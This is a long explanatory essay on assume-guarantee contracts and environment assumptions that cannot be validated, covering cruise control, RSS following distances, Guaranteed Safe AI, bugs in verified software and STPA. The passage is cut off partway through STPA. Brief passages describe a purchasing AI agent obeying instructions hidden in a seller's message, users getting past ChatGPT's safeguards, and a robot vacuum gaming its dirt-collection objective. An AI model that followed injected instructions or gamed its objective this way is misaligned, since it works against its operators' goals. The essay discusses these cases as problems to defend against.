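# Assume-guarantee contracts whose environment assumptions cannot be validated

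## What does an assume-guarantee contract promise?

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one part of a larger system. Its assumption describes how the rest of the world has to behave, and its guarantee describes what the part will do as long as the rest of the world behaves that way. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and other systems that combine software and machinery use these contracts to divide a design among teams and suppliers, so that each can build and check its own piece without having the others. This works well when every assumption about a piece's surroundings matches a guarantee made about another piece. But many of the things a system depends on come with no guarantee, including drivers, weather, institutions and software that other people run, some of it now AI. An engineer can write down assumptions about these and reason from them correctly, but still be unable to confirm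 in advance that they hold. It is then unclear how much the contract's guarantee is worth.

Assume-guarantee contracts come from the study of program correctness. C. A. R. Hoare described a piece of code by a triple, {A} c {B}, which means that if A is true before the program c runs, B is true after it finishes. Bertrand Meyer later built the same idea into the programming language Eiffel as "design by contract", in which the caller must meet a routine's preconditions and the routine must then satisfy its postconditions. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) traces the theory from this early work to its modern form, which deals with components that keep running and reacting to their surroundings.

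### A contract as two sets of behaviours

*Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation*, by Kang, Ganlath and colleagues, gives a contract for adaptive cruise control, the feature that holds a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead. The feature receives information about the leading car over the vehicle's internal network, and the contract assumes that the network never takes more than 100 ms to deliver a message. For safety, the contract guarantees that the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until the cars would touch if neither changed speed, stays at 3 s or more. For traffic flow, it guarantees that the gap to the leading car keeps returning to 20 m or less.

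The cruise controller is the component here, the part of the system that the contract binds. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect it, including the leading car, its driver and the road. The environment also includes the network, which is in the same vehicle, because the controller has no power over it.

To make this exact, Incer Romeo starts from the set of all conceivable behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of every quantity of interest: each message delay, the distance between the cars, their speeds, the acceleration commands. A component M is the set of behaviours it can exhibit. A property is also a set of behaviours, namely those with some quality that the designer cares about, and both the assumption A and the guarantee G are properties in this sense. The contract is the pair (A, G). An environment is acceptable if all its behaviours lie in A, and M satisfies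 the contract if, joined to any acceptable environment, it produces only behaviours in G. Joining two things means keeping the behaviours that both of them permit, which is set intersection. Since A itself is the largest acceptable environment, a single test covers them all:

M ∩ A ⊆ G

Now take any behaviour of M. If it lies in A, the test puts it in G. If it does not, it lies in the complement of A, written ¬A. So the test amounts to

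M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

and the second form makes plain how much the contract leaves open. Suppose that one message takes 101 ms. The run now lies in ¬A, and any continuation of it complies, including one in which the car accelerates into the vehicle ahead. In the words of Kang and colleagues, the component may "behave in an arbitrary manner and still fulfill its assigned contract". The literal reading is stranger still. A requires every message in the run to be on time, so one late message expels the whole run from A, the hours before it included. If the time to collision fell to 1 s on a perfect network in the morning and a message came late in the afternoon, there was formally no breach. (Some newer contracts also bind the component outside A; the plain kind does not.)

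Two checks apply to a contract alone, before anything is built. A contract is compatible if some environment could meet its assumption, that is, if A ≠ ∅. It is consistent if some feasible component could implement it. Compatibility is a very weak condition. The cruise contract is compatible if there is a single conceivable run in which all the messages arrive within 100 ms. No calculation on A can determine whether the network in a particular car produces such runs on a particular day.

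Consistency would be nearly as easy to achieve if any set of behaviours counted as a component, because one could then meet the guarantee by leaving the awkward behaviours out. For example, the set of runs in which the leading car never brakes does very well on time to collision, but no cruise controller can stop other drivers from braking. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) rules this out by requiring an implementation to be receptive, meaning that it must accept every possible history of the quantities it does not control. Under that condition, no controller can implement the cruise contract as it stands. If a car cuts in ten metres ahead while the gap is closing at ten metres a second, the time to collision is 1 s whatever the controller does, even if every message arrives on time. A therefore needs to cover more than network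 delay. When Kang and colleagues estimate the gap, they use a constant for the leading car's hardest braking, which amounts to a further assumption that their A leaves out. This is a minor fault in a simplified teaching example, but it shows how easily an assumption can be left out of the formula.

### Refinement, composition and the edge of the system

A contract can be stricter than another, and the theory needs to say when. Contract C = (A, G) refines C′ = (A′, G′) if

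A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′

In words, C allows every environment that C′ allows, and every component that satisfies C also satisfies C′. For example, suppose a cruise controller's contract allows delays of up to 200 ms and promises a time to collision of 4 s, with the gap clause unchanged. This contract refines the original, so a carmaker can install the controller wherever the design calls for one that satisfies the original contract.

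Composition gives the contract of two components working together. The formula is cleanest when each contract is in what Incer Romeo calls saturated form, with G replaced by G ∪ ¬A, a change that makes no difference to which components satisfy it. Then

C ∥ C′ = ((A ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(G ∩ G′), G ∩ G′)

Two composed components together deliver both guarantees. Their environment must meet both assumptions, except in runs that the two guarantees already exclude. This exception allows one component to ensure that the other's assumption holds.

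A worked case makes the formula less opaque. Suppose that the supplier of the car's network offers a contract of its own: provided that traffic on the network stays below some limit, every message arrives within 100 ms. Write L for the runs in which traffic stays below the limit, D for those in which delays stay within 100 ms, and T for those that meet the cruise controller's guarantee. The network's contract is (L, D) and the controller's is (D, T). Saturated, their guarantees are D ∪ ¬L and T ∪ ¬D. Putting these into the formula, the assumption of the pair simplifies to

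L ∪ (D ∩ ¬T)

The second piece consists of runs in which messages arrive on time but the cruise controller still violates its guarantee, and a conforming controller never produces such runs. So the pair's only requirement on the outside world is L. The requirement on delay is gone because the network's guarantee satisfies it. Engineers say that the guarantee discharges the assumption. Discharging an assumption means showing that it holds, either by proof about another component, as here, or by evidence about the world. Benveniste and colleagues describe this effect as each component acting as a partial environment for the other.

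This makes contracts attractive in a supply chain. A carmaker writes a contract C for the whole vehicle function, picks contracts C₁ to Cₙ for the parts, checks that C₁ ∥ … ∥ Cₙ refines C, and assigns the parts to different firms. If each firm's product satisfies its own contract, the assembled system satisfies C, and the carmaker knows this before any of the products exist.

The limit L, however, is still an assumption. The carmaker can discharge it with a contract for the device that schedules the traffic, but that contract will have its own assumption, perhaps about the power supply, and so on outwards. *Contract-Based Reasoning for Component Systems with Complex Interactions* (Quinton, Graf and Passerone, 2010) gives the general pattern. To show that a set of parts delivers the contract of the whole, it is enough to prove that the parts' guarantees together satisfy that contract, and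 that each part's assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees plus a global assumption about the surroundings of the whole system. (The rule requires that the parts can safely rely on one another in a circle, which is not true for every way of connecting them.) The global assumption expresses whatever the designers happen to know about those surroundings. It is taken as given, and none of the proofs establishes it.

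Designers can move this boundary but cannot remove it. Some supplier's contract will still depend on rain, or on the driver of the car ahead, and no component provides a guarantee about either that a proof could use.

### Promises about time

Kang and colleagues write their contract in signal temporal logic, a language of formulas about quantities that change over time. The operator □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so that the cruise contract becomes

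A: □(delay ≤ 100 ms)

G: □(ttc ≥ 3 s) ∧ □◇(gap ≤ 20 m)

where ttc is the time to collision and ∧ means "and". The combination □◇ says that at every moment there is still some present or later moment at which the gap is 20 m or less. A further operator, U, means "until", and any of the three can carry a time interval. For instance, (acceleration ≤ 0) U[0, 5 s] (ttc ≥ 3 s) requires the car not to speed up until the time to collision is back to 3 s, and requires that to happen within five seconds.

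The two clauses of the guarantee are different kinds of property. □(ttc ≥ 3 s) is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A violation occurs at a definite moment, so a recording that ends when the time to collision reaches 2.9 s proves it, whatever the car does afterwards. □◇(gap ≤ 20 m) is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can refute it. Even if the gap has stood at 60 m for an hour, the car may still close up tomorrow. A promise of "eventually" without a deadline therefore commits a supplier to very little. A customer who cares about traffic flow would do better to ask for ◇[0, 60 s] instead of ◇. A one-minute recording can refute the bounded version, so it is strictly a safety property. The assumption about delay is also a safety property, so anyone timing the messages can detect its failure at the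 first late one.

The logic also defines a robustness value, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. For the clause ttc ≥ 3 s, the value at any moment is ttc − 3, so a time to collision of 1 s gives −2. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and negation flips the sign. If the time to collision reads 5, 3.4 and 4 s, "always at least 3 s" has a value of 0.4. If the gap meanwhile reads 35, 24 and 18 m, "eventually at most 20 m" has a value of 2, and the two clauses joined by "and" have a value of 0.4. A positive value reliably means that the formula is satisfied, and a negative value that it is violated. The size needs more care, because the combined value came from comparing seconds with metres. If the gap had been measured in kilometres, the combined value would have been 0.002.

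### The world and the specification

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to achieve before anybody builds it, had described the same structure in the 1990s in a form that puts the weight on the world outside the machine. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions. The requirement R is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The environment assertion E is what is true in the world whatever the machine does. The specification S is how the machine must behave at its interface with the world. The engineer's task is to find an S for which

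E, S ⊢ R

that is, for which R follows by deduction from E and S. The environment assertion stands where A stands in a contract, the requirement where G stands, and a machine built to S plays the part of M.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, apply this to a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that nobody enters without paying, so entries must never exceed coins. The machine can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect entries. The specification therefore has to rely on facts about turnstiles. Pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes and it is enough to keep pushes from outnumbering coins. A locked barrier does not move. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 ms between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 ms between that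 entry and the next push. From these facts, Jackson and Zave derive an instruction that a programmer can implement without knowing anything about zoos: when the barrier is unlocked and pushes equal coins, lock it within 760 ms, unless another coin arrives first.

The other requirement is that people who have paid can get in. Jackson and Zave point out that no machine can meet this strictly, because the queue, a police cordon or the visitor's own change of mind may prevent entry. They weaken it to a requirement that the machine itself shall not prevent entry, which no longer guarantees that people get in and covers only the part that a programmer can control.

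Jackson insists that the relation between E, S and R is an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if E and S then R" would in general be another assertion about the environment that someone would have to check. The entailment means that anyone who accepts E and S can derive R by logic alone, without further facts about the world. The proof therefore supports the step from E and S to R, but not E itself. Jackson and Zave note that observation could disprove their first fact about the turnstile, for example by showing that two pushes in a row are possible. The derivation would then still be correct, but visitors could enter without paying. Checking whether E matches the world and whether R matches what the customer meant is validation, which requires observing real turnstiles.

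van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, sorts the contents of E by how far one can lean on them. Some are laws of nature. Some are hypotheses that usually hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. And some are expectations of people, such as that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator, which the machine has no means of enforcing.

Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The brake should come off when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants, but it can sense engine speed. The designer assumes that engine speed rises exactly when someone presses the accelerator, and that someone presses the accelerator exactly when the driver wants to start, so the controller releases the brake when engine speed rises. The reasoning is correct, but the first assumption is false. On a hot day the air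 conditioning comes on and raises engine speed, and the brake releases with nobody's foot on the pedal. Van Lamsweerde suggests, more tentatively, that a real accident, an Airbus A320's landing at Warsaw in the rain, might have come from a tacit assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. That assumption is false when the tyres ride on a film of water.

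The handbrake case is a silent failure, because the assumption stops holding and nothing in the system detects it. A late message on the cruise controller's network need not be a silent failure, since a program can measure delay if someone has designed it to. The handbrake controller has no signal for the driver's intention. Its only evidence is engine speed, which looks the same whether the driver's foot or a compressor raises it. An engineer who compared the controller's log with its specification after the car had rolled away would find that it had done as specified.

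## Can assumptions about people, institutions and AI systems be stated precisely?

The designer's assumptions about the handbrake together amounted to the claim that engine speed rises exactly when the driver wants to set off. This claim about a person is precise enough for a machine to act on, but it is false. To make an assumption both precise and true, a designer has to choose variables that describe the environment, set bounds on how they behave, and find some reason to believe that the real environment stays within those bounds. The handbrake's designer went wrong in choosing the variables, because no bound on engine speed would have captured what the driver wanted.

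### Choosing the variables

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) explains that proving a property of an AI-based system requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and a statement of the property. Engineers have supplied all three for device drivers and for the protocols that keep a processor's memory caches consistent. These systems have a well-defined interface with their environment, so engineers who don't know what the environment will do can model it as doing anything the interface permits, subject to a few constraints.

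Seshia and colleagues contrast this with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where "it may be impossible even to precisely define all the variables". Whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb can depend on where she is looking, whether her bus is about to leave, or what her dog has seen. A formal assumption can include only variables that someone has listed, and nothing in the formula shows whether a relevant one was left out.

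Learning a model of people from data does not avoid this problem. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a person's goals from their behaviour, but Seshia and colleagues point out that its accuracy depends on features that a designer has coded by hand and on the amount and quality of the data.

Still, a designer needs only the variables through which the environment can break the guarantee. For a car that must not hit the one ahead, the list may be short, because the other driver's mood matters only through how their car moves. The list is much harder to draw up when people or organisations affect a system in ways that do not reduce to a few physical quantities.

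### A driver, a bank and another AI agent

Suppose that a car steers itself on motorways and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Its designer might assume

□(request → ◇[0, 10 s] hands on wheel)

where → means "implies". So whenever the car asks, the driver's hands are on the wheel within ten seconds. A sensor can check this. But a driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel satisfies the formula without knowing why the car asked or what is in front of it. The designer can add a camera and require that the driver's eyes be on the road, which improves the assumption without closing the gap, since people can look at a hazard and fail to register it. What the guarantee depends on is that the driver is ready to drive, and each formula replaces this with something a sensor can measure. (How quickly drivers do respond is a separate, empirical question.)

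Now suppose that a program pays a company's staff and guarantees that wages arrive by the last working day of the month. It depends on a bank, so its designer assumes

□((order before 15:00 ∧ sufficient balance) → ◇[0, 24 h] credited)

This is true on most days, but it leaves out that the bank can hold a payment that looks like fraud, freeze the account on a court's order, or change the cut-off time. The designer could add "unless the bank suspects fraud", but the program cannot read that variable, and its value depends on the judgement of the bank's staff. An institution can also change the meaning of a variable without changing its value, a difficulty that the driver did not raise. The bank's terms define "credited". If the bank changes them so that it can recall a payment for several days after crediting it, the formula may stay true every month while some employees lose their wages.

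The third case is a purchasing agent, an AI system that buys parts for a factory by exchanging messages with a seller's AI agent. Its designer assumes that every quote contains a price, a quantity and a date, and that the seller delivers on those terms:

□(quote accepted → ◇[0, 48 h] delivered as quoted)

This constrains only three fields and the delivery, but the purchasing agent reads the whole message, and any part of it can affect what the agent does. The text around the price might be accurate but misleading, or it might contain instructions that the purchasing agent follows. An assumption that messages contain no harmful instructions would be hard to state precisely, because "harmful instruction" is no easier to define than "ready to drive". It may be better to avoid this assumption by isolating the purchasing agent so that only the three fields reach it. The seller may also replace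 the model behind its agent overnight, and a year of good deliveries would then be evidence only about the old system.

### How much to assume

A designer who has settled on the variables must still choose the bounds. A weaker assumption allows more behaviours, so it is more likely to be true, but it demands more of the component and makes the guarantee harder to prove. If the assumption is too weak, no design can meet the guarantee.

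Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in which one can measure this trade-off in metres. The authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Part of their model is a rule for how far to stay behind another car. In the worst case the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind needs a response time ρ before it reacts. During that time it may even be speeding up, at a rate of up to a_accel. After that it brakes at a rate of at least a_min until it stops. If the car ahead never brakes harder than a_max, the smallest safe gap is

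d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

or zero if this is negative, where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The proof takes the front car to be the harder braker. Once the two cars are at the same speed, the front car is therefore always the slower one afterwards, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. So if there is no overlap at the start, it is enough to compare the places where they come to rest.

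Two cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car has a response time of 1 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and it then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. During its response it covers up to 26 m and may reach 27 m/s. It then needs up to 27²/8, or 91.1 m, to stop, for a total of 117.1 m. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most, it travels at least 25²/16, or 39.1 m, before it stops, so the rear car needs a gap of about 78 m. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it may stop within 31.3 m, and the rear car needs about 86 m.

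The table shows the downsides of different bounds. The values in the last column are for a lane where every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Gap required at 25 m/s | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 55 m | 1,510 |
| 8 m/s² | 78 m | 1,080 |
| 10 m/s² | 86 m | 990 |
| no limit | 117 m | 740 |

The assumption gets weaker with each row of the table, and the road carries fewer cars. With no limit, the rule treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say "does not allow a normal flow of traffic".

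The stronger assumption has a drawback too, because the cars can collide if it is false. Suppose the rear car keeps a 78 m gap because its designer assumed that the car in front would brake at no more than 8 m/s², but that car brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car does no better than its contract requires, it is still moving at about 8 m/s (28 km/h) when it hits the other car. The rear car cannot tell beforehand that the assumption is false, because it cannot know what brakes the car ahead has.

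Weakening the assumption sometimes leaves no usable design. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car on a multi-lane motorway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If those cars may do anything physically possible, no action by the car in the middle rules out a collision, so a controller could satisfy the guarantee only by keeping the car off the road. The cruise contract had the same problem with cars that cut in. Weak assumptions can also make verification harder. Seshia and colleagues observe that if a model lets the environment do too much, the verification tool reports many "bugs" that could never happen and becomes useless in practice. Ideally, they want the weakest assumption that suffices (computing it is a separate problem), but they accept that designers may have to settle for a stronger one that a monitor can check and a human operator can understand.

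### Who decides what is foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, because these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. Their model is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. The model's guarantee is therefore that the car will never cause a collision, though it may still be in one. If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed bound and the rear car hits it, the rear car has kept its contract. The bound thus serves as a prediction about other drivers and also determines who is at fault in a crash, and it can allocate blame fairly even if it is a poor prediction.

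The law has mostly used words where the formula requires a number. In 2021 a United Nations body approved a regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, under which such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation measures "preventable" against the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver, but gives no number for "foreseeable". de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, expect developers and authorities to disagree about what the requirement means.

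The IEEE, a professional body for engineers that publishes technical standards, took up the problem in IEEE 2846-2022. In a presentation of the draft, IEEE (2022) defined reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard goes through a set of common driving situations and lists the quantities that a developer must bound in each. For a car following another road user, the quantity is the other's braking, and the assumption is written

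β(t) ≤ β_max

where β(t) is the braking rate at time t. The standard thus settles which variables to consider, at least for motion in those situations, and leaves β_max as a symbol. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving (2024)* notes that IEEE 2846 expects regulators or manufacturers to refine the assumptions further. IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote the standard, places errors of perception and prediction outside its scope and disclaims any guarantee of overall safety.

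Regulators had supplied few numbers at that point, and IEEE could cite only two precedents. One was a German rule that lets a developer assume that vehicles ahead brake at 10 m/s² at most. In the example above, that means 86 m. Where no such rule applies, the manufacturer has to choose a value, and the research literature does not settle the choice. The working group's review of published pedestrian speeds included maxima of 1.8 m/s for walking, 4.6 m/s for a jaywalker and 12.4 m/s for running. A car that had to allow for everyone on the pavement moving at 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters, could hardly move through a town.

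One possible remedy is to measure local traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applies the standard's method to almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h, and takes the largest observed value of each quantity. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the leading vehicle's hardest braking was about 2.0 m/s². Cyclists braked at up to 2.5 m/s².

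At 2.0 m/s² the distance formula no longer applies, because the front car would be braking less hard than the rear one. A direct calculation for 25 m/s, with the other values as before, gives a gap of 6 m instead of 78 m. A sensible designer would not use a figure from campus streets on a motorway, but the result shows that the maximum from a short recording reflects ordinary driving. Emergency stops are rare, and three hours of ordinary driving will usually not include one.

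de Gelder and Op den Camp offer a more careful procedure, which starts from a threshold ε, in events per hour of driving. They estimate from data how often a type of situation occurs, such as another car cutting in, and how its parameters vary. They then look for the range of parameters that satisfies

(expected occurrences per hour) × (probability of falling outside the range) = ε

Everything inside the range counts as foreseeable. Suppose cut-ins happen five times an hour and ε is one in 10,000 hours. The range must then include all but one in 50,000 cut-ins. A developer would need around 10,000 hours of recorded driving to expect even one case beyond it. With less data, the developer has to extrapolate, and one of the two methods in the paper does so by fitting a curve to the most extreme values. The procedure also assumes that the data come from the conditions in which the car will operate.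 This is an improvement on arguing about the word "reasonably", because the two sides can now argue about ε and the data, although somebody still has to choose ε.

A later recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024), goes a little further towards specifying numbers. It describes approaches for choosing the values and for validating the choice by analysing the output of the safety model that uses them. This analysis can show that a value of β_max leads to sensible following distances, but it provides no evidence on whether drivers ahead keep within β_max.

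### Guaranteed Safe AI

Cars are a favourable case, since other road users affect them mainly by moving. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending the approach to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. They want developers of dangerous systems to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, produced using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after collective deliberation. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability that it does not.

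In the terms of contracts, the world model takes the place of A and the specification takes the place of G. The proposal therefore faces the problem of this section on a very large scale, and its answer is conservative over-approximation. The world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, "if feasible", should allow more than can really happen. The logic is simple. Let W be the behaviours that the real world can produce, Ŵ those that the world model allows, and M the AI system. Then

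if W ⊆ Ŵ and M ∩ Ŵ ⊆ G, then M ∩ W ⊆ G

Let W be the set of behaviors the real environment can produce, Ŵ the set the model allows, M the system's behaviors, and G the behaviors that satisfy the guarantee. If Ŵ contains all of W, a proof that M ∩ Ŵ ⊆ G also covers the real environment. The verifier can prove this inclusion, but it cannot check that W ⊆ Ŵ, because it has access only to the model.

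Most of the objections to this proposal predate it, and some come from people who later co-wrote it, including Russell, Tegmark and Seshia. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) notes that a verified AI system can still do harm if its assumption φ about the environment is false, as the handbrake's was, or if its requirement ψ is wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can do so by emptying its container onto the floor and starting again. The paper adds that nobody can verify ψ itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

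Over-approximation is meant to deal with a false φ, but it runs into the same trade-off. Enlarging Ŵ makes it more likely that W ⊆ Ŵ and less likely that any useful system satisfies M ∩ Ŵ ⊆ G. Enlarging the bounds also helps only with variables that the designers have listed. The most cautious row of the table above allows the car ahead to stop dead, which covers any braking. It does not cover a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind, because the formula is based on the premise that cars do not reverse. Similarly, wider bounds cannot account for the pedestrian's dog or the text around the seller's price unless the designers have already included them as variables.

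Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a further objection to driving simulators, which applies equally to world models. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program to within one in a billion. The developer then changes the program, and with a probability of one in a hundred million the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include the human drivers' reaction, since the old program never provoked it, so its accuracy on the old program is no evidence of its accuracy on the new one. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving program.

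Proponents reply that testing rests on strong assumptions too. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if a car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them. Testers can also miss problems. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory helped to bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. Proponents add that a guarantee need not depend on a single world model. It can use a probability distribution over several, and can allow for uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

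The comparison with testing is fair, and it shows that refusing to model the world does not avoid assumptions about it. The example of bridges supports the proposal less than it appears to. People affect a bridge mainly through their weight, so an engineer can bound the load without knowing anything else about them. The car ahead is similar, since its driver matters only through its motion, but the purchasing agent is in a different situation.

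Russell and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to verify only that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, without modelling the real environment. Such a guarantee needs no premise like W ⊆ Ŵ, but it gives correspondingly less assurance to anyone the system's actions affect, and the handbrake controller would have satisfied it.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and say that developers should assume that conditions will shift. They use this to argue against relying on tests, whose results come from the old conditions. The same argument applies to relying on a world model, unless its writers had already listed the variables that the new situations involve.

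## How are unstated assumptions found?

A proof depends only on its stated premises, so it remains valid whether or not an omitted condition holds in the world.

A failed proof can show engineers which assumption is missing. Suppose a model of the cruise controller lets the car ahead brake at any rate. The proof fails, and the verification tool returns a run in which the car ahead stops almost instantly, so the engineer sees that the model needs a limit on braking. But the tool can return only runs that the model allows. If the model uses a single variable, gap, for both the distance between the cars and the distance the sensor reports, it allows no run in which the sensor is wrong. Once the engineer adds the braking limit, the proof succeeds, even though it relies on an unstated assumption that the sensor is perfect.

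Failed proofs can still reveal many unstated assumptions. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can build formally verified software, includes an audit of its own specifications. AI systems tried to prove that a specification was false of the reference program, that no program could satisfy it, or that it contradicted another specification. In the 43 released projects, this turned up 38 defective specifications, which the benchmark's makers confirmed by hand. The largest cluster of false ones, seven in a single project, lacked conditions on inputs, so they claimed something for every input that was true only for some. The audit could find these because it had a reference program to check the claims against.

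That check is missing if the mistake is in the designers' view of the world. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), an article on handling software flaws now that they are easy to find, gives the example of a trust boundary, the line between inputs that a program must check and inputs that it may accept. If a specification puts the line in the wrong place, a proof will confirm that the program respects the wrong line. The article adds that writing a specification at least forces somebody to say early on where the line is. It warns that a team under pressure to release may weaken the specification until the proof passes. A team with a contract can likewise get a proof to pass by strengthening A.

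### Bugs in verified software

Another way to find overlooked assumptions is to look at where verified software goes wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs that each keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code and tested the servers with a tool that repeated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. They also checked whether bugs found in one system, or in unverified systems, occurred in the others.

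"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. More than eight months of searching found none in the protocols by which the servers coordinate. Eleven were in the shim layer, a thin piece of mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can drop or repeat messages. If an old update arrived twice, a server could apply it again and overwrite newer data. In Verdi, the server crashed if a read from the network returned only part of a client's request, because the code relied on one read returning all of it. Another crash occurred in a function that the proof did cover, which ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof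 did not reason about memory.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these let incorrect programs pass. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's servers detect repeated requests and carry them out only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not regard the feature as part of the property they had proved. But a programmer who relied on the proof could charge a customer twice if a later change to IronFleet broke the feature. The episode also suggests searching for gaps by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether it still passes verification, a method the researchers partly automated.

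Three prototypes are a small sample, but later cases follow a similar pattern. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attack on a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. An AI agent ran the program 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime, the support code on which every Lean program depends. It also crashed the unverified code that reads file headers, using a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes.

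Researchers disagree about how often the specifications of verified cryptographic libraries are wrong. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that over a decade of projects, bugs had kept appearing in unverified stubs and wrappers, while large verified components had stayed free of them. He acknowledged two errors in the mathematical specifications of an older library, HACL\*, but said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company, Cryspen. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) then reported three, two in the specification and one in a proof. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, so both sides have reputations at stake,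 but they agree that most of the bugs are in unverified code. Specification errors are the harder problem because a proof doesn't reveal them.

A machine-checked proof also rests on the assumption that the program checking it is correct. According to Openwall (2026), which publishes security notices, someone posted a Lean proof in July 2026 that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean and an independent checker both accepted it. Three days later a user traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof.

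### Working backwards from harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from the harm that designers want to avoid. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because accidents often happen even when every component does what its specification requires. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Parked cars move with their engines off on Washington State's car ferries, so the devices disabled the cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. The devices had worked correctly, but their designers had assumed that a parked car moves only when somebody is stealing it.

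The analysis has four steps. In the cruise controller example, the analysts first list the losses that matter, such as injury to people, and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a system state that will cause a loss in some worst-case environment. Here, the hazard is that the car is too close to the vehicle ahead for its speed. Inverting this hazard gives a constraint, which is roughly the safety clause of the contract, □(ttc ≥ 3 s).

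Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The driver switches the controller on and sets a speed. The controller commands the engine and brakes, and receives road reports over the network. Each controller, human or machine, has a process model, which is its representation of the controlled process's state. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the Mars Polar Lander to show how a process model can be wrong. The legs vibrated as they unfolded, sensors registered the vibration as a landing, and the computer switched off the engines while the lander was still 40 m above the ground.

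In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe if given, withheld, given at the wrong time, or kept up for too long. One unsafe control action is for the controller to command acceleration or hold speed while the car is closing on a slower vehicle.

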